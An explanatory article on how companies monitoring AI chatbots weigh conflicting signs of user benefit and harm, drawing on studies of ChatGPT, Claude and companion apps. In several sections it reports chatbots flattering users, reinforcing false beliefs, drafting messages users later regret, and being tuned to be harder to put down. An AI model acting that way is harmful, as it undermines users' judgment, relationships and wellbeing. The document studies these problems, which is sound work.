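# How to weigh conflicting signs of user wellbeing when monitoring AI chatbots

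## What is monitored, and when do the signals conflict?

People use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for everything from debugging code to planning a holiday, and some also talk to them about loneliness or a failing marriage. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for a continuing social or romantic relationship with the user. Companies that run either kind of chatbot collect signs of how their users are doing and must decide what to do about them.

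Nobody can directly observe whether a chatbot has made a person's life better, so companies rely on measurable proxies. A benefit signal is a proxy that suggests the chatbot helped, such as a high rating, less loneliness or better sleep. A harm indicator is one that suggests it hurt the person, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or withdrawal from friends. Neither is conclusive. For example, lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, in which case loneliness among heavy users is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect on them.

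Take an invented user, Ruth, who has talked to a chatbot most evenings for several months. She rates her chats highly and she sleeps better than she used to. She also sees her friends less often, and one night she types that she cannot face an evening without the chatbot. A company that had only the first two facts would leave her alone. With only the last two, it would probably want to do something. This is a signal conflict: harm indicators and benefit signals about the same user, group or model point to different decisions. (A mixture of good and bad signs is not enough. If every sign in the mixture supports the same response, there is nothing to resolve.)

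Ruth's case also depends on the distinction between emotional reliance and emotional overreliance. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort and emotional regulation, which is not harmful in itself; people do the same with diaries and pets. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. One sign that Ruth has moved from reliance to overreliance would be functional impairment, meaning damage to her relationships, work, study, health or daily duties. Her lapsed friendships might be an example, or they might have lapsed for an unrelated reason, such as her friends having children.

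### How a company observes use

The easiest signal to collect is the rating, usually given with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer. Each rating covers one answer at one moment, and ratings come only from users who bother to click.

Usage logs cover every user and record when each one opened the product and for how long. OpenAI used them in October 2026 to report that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The second number is more useful for monitoring because the people at risk may be a small minority whom an average hides. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for that minority by identifying anyone whose count of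 spoken messages on a given day put them among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They kept tracking those people, compared them with randomly chosen voice users, and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. But a log of Ruth's use would show only that she comes back every night at ten, not why.

A company can ask users why. Phang and colleagues showed both groups an 11-question pop-up survey and got 4,076 responses. They warned that respondents to such a survey are self-selected, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. In the first round, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), 69% said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to, and over a third said they sometimes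 used it out of habit. The main result in Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. That is a correlation among Claude users and may not carry over to companion apps. If it does hold more widely, the logs are a poor guide to wellbeing, and surveys are a better one despite self-selection. The company would also learn about Ruth's sleep only if she mentioned it in a survey or a chat.

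Most of what users mention comes up in their chats, and there are far too many chats for people to read. Companies therefore run classifiers over them, which are programs, often language models themselves, that label messages, conversations or users. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them. Each is a written instruction that gives a language model a snippet of conversation and a question to answer with yes, no or unsure, such as whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 look for narrower cues, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has come back positive, which saves a great deal of computing on conversations that show none of the broad signs. The researchers made about 36 million classifications on over 3 million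 conversations this way, with no human reading them.

The researchers expected some labels to be wrong. In one version of the method, one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, so long conversations get flagged more easily than short ones. The researchers treated the labels as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT, not as a precise account of any one conversation. That makes the labels good enough for a research paper but a weaker basis for deciding what to do about Ruth.

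Anthropic uses a similar method. It sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. Anthropic used the findings in training later models, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as its predecessor in relationship guidance. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.) Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations for cases where the chatbot undermines a user's own judgment.

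What a classifier counts depends heavily on how its makers define the category. Anthropic has put "affective" conversations at 2.9% of Claude use. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI document obtained by The New York Times puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. The two products may well differ, but the definitions do too, so the gap doesn't show a fivefold difference in how emotional the users are.

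People read some chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

The remaining channels concern models more than users. Before a release, expert testers try the new model and judge its answers. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the model's actual ones, though they did not always agree. OpenAI also added automated tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which it grades with language models. Around release, a company can run an A/B test, showing different users different versions and comparing the results. A randomized trial is a more careful version of this. In one, Phang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days and measured loneliness,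 socializing and dependence as well as use.

These channels measure different things, so good results on one need not mean good results on another. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 132 studies and sorted their measures into attributes of the chatbot, the user's experience of it, and changes in the user, including sleep and social relationships. The review found only weak links between automated measures of the chatbot's performance and users' wellbeing. The studies were mostly small and short, and they concerned mental health chatbots, so the finding may not fully apply to ChatGPT. Still, it is a reason for caution when a company infers from scores of its model's replies that its users are well.

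Outsiders can check little of this. Data on real use is held by "a handful of labs", as Anthropic puts it, so independent researchers mostly have to rely on the analyses those labs publish. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data through its privacy-preserving analysis tool.

### How many people are affected

The best-known figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on October 27, 2025. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer used that number to estimate how many people the psychosis percentage represented. The last column below does the same for all three percentages.

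| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

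To make these estimates, OpenAI first wrote what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then estimated how often real traffic matched them. The figures therefore cover people whose messages fit a definition. They are not diagnoses, and they leave out anyone who is suicidal but does not tell ChatGPT. One person can show more than one sign, so adding the percentages for the three groups would count some people more than once.

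OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers "may change materially" as it refined its taxonomies and methods, and as users' behavior changed. When cases are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot. If a revised definition caught one extra user in every thousand, it would add 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. A later figure of 0.25% for emotional attachment could therefore mean that more people had become attached, or that OpenAI had changed its definition.

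Newer figures exist, but they measure other things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model. OpenAI deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write one, and labels the result automatically. On that basis it forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. This is a share of the model's replies, so it could stay the same even if the number of users in distress doubled. The audience has grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026). If the 2025 rate for emotional attachment still applied to all of them, that would be 1.8 million people, but that is a large assumption for the reasons OpenAI gave.

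### Three decisions that use the same signals

Suppose the company now has everything there is to know about Ruth. What it should do depends on which decision it is making.

The most immediate decision is how to answer Ruth's message. She has typed that she cannot face an evening without the chatbot, and a reply is due within seconds. Her conflicting signals cause little trouble here, because one reply can take both into account. In a sample answer that OpenAI published, the model replies warmly to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people, adds that it is there to supplement what people give and not to replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. If such a reply misjudges Ruth, she has read a slightly preachy paragraph. But if she had written that she planned to kill herself, the right approach would be a veto rule, under which no benefit signal, including any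 number of thumbs-up clicks, can offset a sufficiently serious harm indicator.

Deciding whether to act on Ruth's pattern of use is harder, because this is where the signals conflict most. Each of her conversations might look fine on its own, with a kind and sensible reply every night, even though she has stopped going out. The alarming sentence might also have been a joke after a bad day. The company could remind her to take a break, as ChatGPT already does in long sessions, ask how she is getting on with her friends, or limit her hours. A limit might help her reconnect with her friends, but it might also make her sleep worse. Each response therefore needs its own action threshold, the probability of harm above which that response does more good than harm. The threshold for a reminder will be far lower than the threshold for a limit. If Ruth were 16, OpenAI's policies would apply stricter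 limits on emotional reliance than they do for adults.

The last decision is whether to release a new model to everyone, and Ruth's case has little bearing on it. Suppose that in a test, 5,000 users sleep better with the new version and 150 other users stop seeing their friends. The signals conflict across the whole group, though not for any one user, and somebody has to weigh the 5,000 against the 150. A test can also miss conflicts within individual users. If the old and new versions produce equally many users like Ruth, an A/B test will show no difference, because it only compares the versions with each other, and the people deciding on the release won't see that her signals conflict.

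OpenAI faced a conflict of this sort in August 2026, when it updated the models behind ChatGPT. One of its pre-release tests has the model talk to simulated users, who are realistic but designed to provoke bad answers, and measures how often its replies break policy. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a statistically significant increase on self-harm, from 3.3% of replies with the old model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. But the new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant and did much better on tests of health advice. In live experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity.

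That may have been the right decision, because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard and OpenAI cautions that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. But the live result is less reassuring than it sounds because the relevant users are so rare. With 100,000 people on each version and the 2025 rate of 0.15%, about 150 users of each version would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the old model failed 3 of them and the new one failed 9, the failure rate would have tripled, but an analyst still could not rule out chance. OpenAI's account of the live experiments gives no sample size, so readers cannot tell whether the experiments were large enough to detect the problem found with simulated users.

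## Can a chatbot make people feel better and more isolated?

Ruth sleeps better than she used to and sees her friends less often. Nobody can tell from her data alone whether the chatbot caused both changes, one of them or neither. Studies of many users can show whether the combination is plausible, and it probably is. There is reasonable evidence that chatbot use can reduce people's contact with others without noticeably changing their mood, and some evidence that it makes people feel better for a while. Most of the effects are small, though, and few researchers have measured benefit and harm in the same people with a proper comparison group.

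### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

At first sight, the 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab found that people felt both better and more isolated. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three modes (text, a neutral professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (set personal topics, set impersonal topics, or anything they liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The questionnaires covered loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

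By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start, and they were socializing slightly less. But all nine groups used a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate its effect from that of the holidays or the time of year. If people in general were staying in more that month, the participants would have socialized less even without using ChatGPT.

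The researchers did randomize the mode and the kind of conversation, so those comparisons deserve more trust. For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice ended up less lonely (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent than people who typed. People with set personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything, so the two signals would conflict slightly for a company choosing between those designs.

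Users of the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 for text users, so the voice seems to have led people to talk longer. Comparing users "for the same amount of time spent" leaves out any harm or good that came from those extra minutes. A company deciding whether to launch the voice would want to include those effects.

More alarmingly, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with it. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Participants also averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial is a poor guide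 to someone who spends whole evenings with a companion app.

Dropout is another worry. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the study, and those who left may have been the ones who found the chatbot upsetting or dull. The researchers also didn't measure dependence until the end of week one, so their baseline includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

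The parallel analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use included a pop-up survey answered by 1,743 heavy voice users and 2,333 randomly chosen ones. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group felt that way. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional cues mostly stayed flat or fell over time. It rose for a few users, and the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those users' lives was the cause.

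OpenAI has since replaced the models in both studies, and GPT-4o is several generations older than GPT-5.6. People's habits may not have changed much, but a comparison between two particular voices is probably out of date.

The trial doesn't settle why good and bad signs appear together. There are at least four possible explanations: lonely people may use chatbots more, relief may come quickly and isolation slowly, chatbots may help some people and harm others, or the measures may capture different things. All four are probably true to some extent. The evidence is strongest for the difference between measures and weakest for the difference in timing.

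### Lonely people may use chatbots more

Under this explanation, isolated people seek out the chatbot, enjoy it, and would have been just as isolated without it, so the chatbot need not do any harm. The 2024 paper *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* raises this worry about earlier research on companion apps, because people with existing mental health problems may be more likely to use such apps.

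In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They found that people who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, after adjusting for how intensively each person used it. The gap was wider among people who used Character.AI most intensively or told it most about themselves. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were also more likely to come for companionship, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbots made up for the missing confidants. Because they surveyed people only once, they could not say whether low wellbeing led to companionship use or resulted from it.

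Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get around this problem with public Reddit posts. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then compared these changes with those among similar Reddit users who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, or didn't post about AI at all. If the share of lonely-sounding posts rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users, for example, and from 4% to 5% among their matches, the estimated effect of Replika would be an increase of two percentage points.

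The results were mixed. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the nearly 2,000 Replika users analyzed wrote more about their relationships, but that their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Matching can account for differences that already showed in people's earlier posts, but not for a bereavement or breakup just before someone downloaded Replika. The 18 companion users interviewed for the study often described turning to a chatbot at such moments. People who join a forum about companionship may also start writing more openly about how they feel, which a classifier would count as growing distress.

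A better way to rule out selection is to assign chatbot access at random, so that the kind of person who uses a chatbot can't explain the results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users. About half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also interacted with more people in person and felt better supported.

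Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the researchers asked what had changed, about 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company that the participant would otherwise have sought from an AI. Even practical requests could add up to more time with others, since someone who asks a neighbor how to unblock a sink may stay to talk.

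The experiment has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, and people who have just given up AI may expect to become more sociable. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so it excluded anyone too attached to agree. Two weeks without AI might also prompt extra phone calls that ordinary use had not been preventing. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that chatbots displace human contact than any correlation with heavy use. Selection probably explains part of that correlation, especially for companion apps, but it can't explain all of it.

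### Relief may be quick and isolation slow

A chatbot answers within seconds, but friendships tend to lapse over months. If this difference in timing explains why users can feel better while becoming more isolated, short studies should find mostly benefits and longer ones should find more harm.

Short studies tend to find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues found an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The finding is evidence of immediate relief, but doesn't show what happens to the user's friendships. A stranger is also a fairly weak comparison. In another study that the paper describes, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI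 companion. That comparison slightly favored the human peers, because the human pairs had met briefly face to face and the chatbot may not have retained earlier sessions. Benefits can last longer than one conversation. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without the app.

For slower effects, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of individual users. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and got answers from 439 of them about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. One standard deviation more interaction with chatbots was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with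 others, and one standard deviation more time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route, which hardly anyone would notice.

The follow-up also doesn't establish which came first. The researchers asked about time spent with others only in the second survey, so participants might have lost touch with their friends before turning to Character.AI. About 63% of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were especially likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully account for people who left for reasons that nobody measured.

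Some evidence hints at a gradual process. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people who had come for entertainment or practical help seem to have found company as well. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, whereas their daily minutes of use made no difference. We would expect this if displacement built up over the years.

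But participants began interacting with more people within the two weeks, and the gap between the groups widened day by day. If chatbots do displace human contact, at least some of it seems to return quickly. Confirming the explanation would require following the same people from early relief to later isolation, which none of these researchers did.

### Chatbots may help some people and harm others

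An average effect near zero can mean that nothing changed for anyone, or that one user made friends, another lost them, and the two effects canceled out.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Across the whole sample, longer sessions did not clearly predict loneliness once the researchers allowed for personality, social circle and problematic use. They then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar answers and settled on seven profiles. The last two columns show how many standard deviations each profile was above or below the average for the whole sample.

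| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |

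Liu and colleagues' "socially fulfilled dependent users" had the longest sessions and the most problematic use. Yet they were less lonely than average, had adequate social connections, and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. Lonely moderate users had almost as much problematic use, but they were very lonely and preferred chatbots to humans. A company that acted on problematic use alone would treat the two groups the same way. Ruth might belong in either group, depending on why she sees less of her friends. Whether scales of problematic use identify harm at all is a separate question.

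The profiles are useful descriptions, but people don't fall neatly into them. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.04, so many users would fit a neighboring profile about as well as their own. The survey also can't show that chatbots made anyone fulfilled or lonely. People who are already cheerful and have plenty of friends may be able to use a chatbot a great deal without losing those friends.

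Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found similar variety among 467 people who used AI for social purposes. The study sorted participants into five profiles, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. On a seven-point scale, loneliness averaged 3.52 for the whole sample, 4.05 among those who treated the AI as an object, and 2.63 among the 6.5% with the most intimate bonds. That is the opposite of what one might fear, but this study too surveyed people only once, and people who form close bonds easily may do so with both humans and chatbots.

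Profiles show that users differ, but experiments are better evidence of whether chatbots affect them differently. In the four-week trial, people who already socialized little ended up socializing less if they had personal conversations with the chatbot rather than open-ended ones. Among people who started out highly dependent, personal conversations reduced dependence. But Fang and colleagues tested many such combinations, so a few of these effects could have appeared by chance. Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had given up AI for two weeks about their social lives. About 42% of the written answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a change that was mixed or for the worse. These are people's own impressions, and some of the changes would have happened anyway, but they suggest that a company should not expect one limit on use to suit everybody.

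### The measures capture different things

A person can be cheerful but isolated, or lonely in a crowded office. If mood, loneliness and time with friends are separate things, a chatbot can improve one while making another worse, and the two effects would not contradict each other.

The sharpest contrast comes from two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). In one, 167 university students read about an interaction with a chatbot that was either emotionally skilled or fairly robotic. Reading about the skilled chatbot raised their psychological wellbeing, which includes positive emotions and self-esteem, but lowered their social wellbeing, which concerns face-to-face relationships. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both effects. In the other experiment,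 some of the 350 students imagined the chatbot sitting in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the physical world. This made both effects stronger.

However, the students were only imagining the scenarios, which couldn't change their actual friendships. The drop in social wellbeing therefore reflects how they felt about seeing people, or how they expected to behave. The experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot could make people feel better and more isolated, but they don't show that this happens to actual users.

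The deactivation experiment is more convincing on this point because it changed people's real use. Loneliness fell and contact with other people rose, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. A company that had asked only about mood might have concluded that two weeks without AI made no difference. User ratings could miss such a change for the same reason, since a user can rightly give a good answer about a blocked sink a high rating whether or not it replaced a chat with the neighbor. If Ruth's company wants to know about her friendships, it will have to ask about them, because it can't infer their state from her better sleep.

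Sahandi and Banks's results support the same conclusion. Their profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in how close and cared for people felt through their relationship with the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Part of that gap exists because the researchers based the profiles partly on questions about bonding with the AI. Still, the 4% figure means a company can infer very little about how lonely someone is from how attached they are to a chatbot.

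Even a single score can combine signals that should be kept separate. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. But the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows that the intensity scale covers much more than hours of use, including whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots and whether they feel out of touch after a while without them. Pride might well go with enjoying life, while feeling out of touch could be an early sign of harm, and the total score doesn't separate them. Zhang and colleagues also didn't find the link with higher wellbeing when they used chat histories donated by 237 participants. A company that combines its own signals into one wellbeing score could easily make the same mistake, and Ruth's score might come out as average.

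## What do satisfaction, return visits and sleep tell a monitor?

A company that keeps its signals separate still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Ruth's high ratings are decent evidence that she liked the answers. Her nightly visits show very little on their own. Her better sleep deserves more weight than either, because sleeping well is good for her in itself.

### Ratings

Most replies never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding chatbot over nine weeks. They typed about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports more frequent ratings for an earlier chatbot. There, 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though 81% of conversations had neither.

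Ratings leave out people who don't bother to click and people who have already stopped using the product. Clicking thumbs up or down on Claude also sends Anthropic the full conversation, so someone who has just described her marriage may prefer not to rate it.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to infer from a developer's next message whether the previous reply had pleased or annoyed them. The model labelled about 8% of messages as positive or negative, and its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. These labels still measure what the user thinks of the answer, and Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

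### Approval of conversations that may do harm

The best evidence on whether people approve of conversations that are bad for them is in *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (January 2026), which reports Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

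Suppose a friend cancels dinner and Ruth asks the chatbot how to interpret it. If the chatbot calls the friend a narcissist, Ruth may form a false belief, which the researchers call reality distortion. If it tells her to put protecting herself above loyalty, it may displace a value she holds (value judgment distortion). If it writes a message ending the friendship and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she would not have chosen herself (action distortion).

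A transcript rarely shows what Ruth values or what she did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations where distortions were hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level is a wide margin on a four-level scale. It can also change whether a conversation is flagged, because the later analysis of thumbs ratings flags moderate conversations but not mild ones.

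Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the sort Ruth has, showed moderate or severe potential of some kind.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than that. Even a small gap in this direction makes low ratings a poor way to find these conversations. The pattern held across topics, so generous ratings from people who discuss relationships can't fully explain it.

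Approval fell well below the baseline where users seemed to have acted on the output or adopted its value judgments. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". This is weak evidence that ratings reveal harm once it has happened, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret something will naturally rate it badly.

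Users who had adopted false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still gave ratings above the baseline. Signs of such beliefs and actions appeared in 0.048% of conversations in the general sample, compared with 0.018% for action distortion. A man who has become convinced that his neighbors are spying on him may be grateful to the chatbot that agreed with him, so his thumbs-up is sincere but a very poor guide to how he is doing.

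Approval can also rise over time while these problems become more common. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased over roughly the same period. As the models improved, fewer people would have complained about simple failures, which would raise both the approval rate and the share of ratings given to other kinds of interaction. The two trends therefore don't show that disempowerment made users happier. But a company tracking only the approval rate would have missed the increase in disempowerment potential.

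Another possible explanation for the high ratings, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people have a robust desire to defer. One of their invented test cases makes this quite plausible. A user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the AI to "just decide". One reply tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but hands the decision back. The researchers' grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, yet plenty of hungry people would prefer it, and it is hard to see how it would harm them. The researchers also say that deference isn't necessarily disempowering.

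Each reading is probably right about some conversations. A thumbs-up looks the same in either case, so the company needs other evidence to tell which reading applies.

The evidence is less alarming on whether training on ratings makes the problem worse. Companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the batches grew. So this model, which Anthropic had trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, didn't favor disempowering replies as users seemed to, but it didn't select against them either.

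### Return visits

A log of return visits covers everyone who comes back but doesn't show why the others left. If Ruth stopped using the chatbot because she had joined a choir, the company would record a lost user, just as it would if the chatbot had upset her.

Return visits are also only loosely related to satisfaction. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were slightly more likely to return in the next (a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation). Time spent can be misleading. Conversations in which developers sounded frustrated ran to about ten messages, compared with six for positive ones, presumably because people kept trying to get a usable answer. The developers were at work and may have had little choice of tool, so satisfaction and return visits could be more closely linked for an app that people use for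 pleasure.

People don't always do what they think is best for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's mathematical model describes how a well-meaning company can make this mistake.

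The model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and takes the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. It was designed for feeds of posts and videos, but an evening of chat is similar enough. Each message is worth $\bar v$ to Ruth on average while she still wants to be there, and it takes up time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each message, she still wants to continue with probability $q$. The message also has a probability $p$ of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

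On average, Ruth reads $1/(1-q)$ messages that she wants and then another $p/(1-p)$ that she doesn't. Her expected session length $T$ and the session's expected net value to her, $S$, are therefore

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The impulsive part makes the session longer and less valuable. In the invented examples below, a message is worth 1.5 to Ruth while she wants it and nothing after that, and the time it takes is worth 1. Each wanted message therefore leaves her 0.5 better off, and each unwanted one leaves her 1 worse off.

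| Version of the chatbot | Wanted messages | Unwanted messages | Session length | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better conversation | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The company sees only session length, so an A/B test of the second and third versions would show a tie, although one is worth seven times as much to Ruth as the other. If the company then made the chatbot any harder to put down than the last version, she would lose more from a session than she gained, and she would quit altogether. The usage figures would keep improving until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in how hard it is to put down, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

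This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show that any particular chatbot works this way. It also doesn't imply that everything tempting is bad. A funnier chatbot might be both more enjoyable and harder to leave, in which case session length and value would rise together up to a point.

In the model, return visits are better evidence than long sessions. Ruth's considered self decides whether to open the app, so if she comes back, she must expect the visit to be worth more than nothing. But she would come back every evening whether she expected it to be worth 1 or 7. She might also open the app out of habit, without making that judgment.

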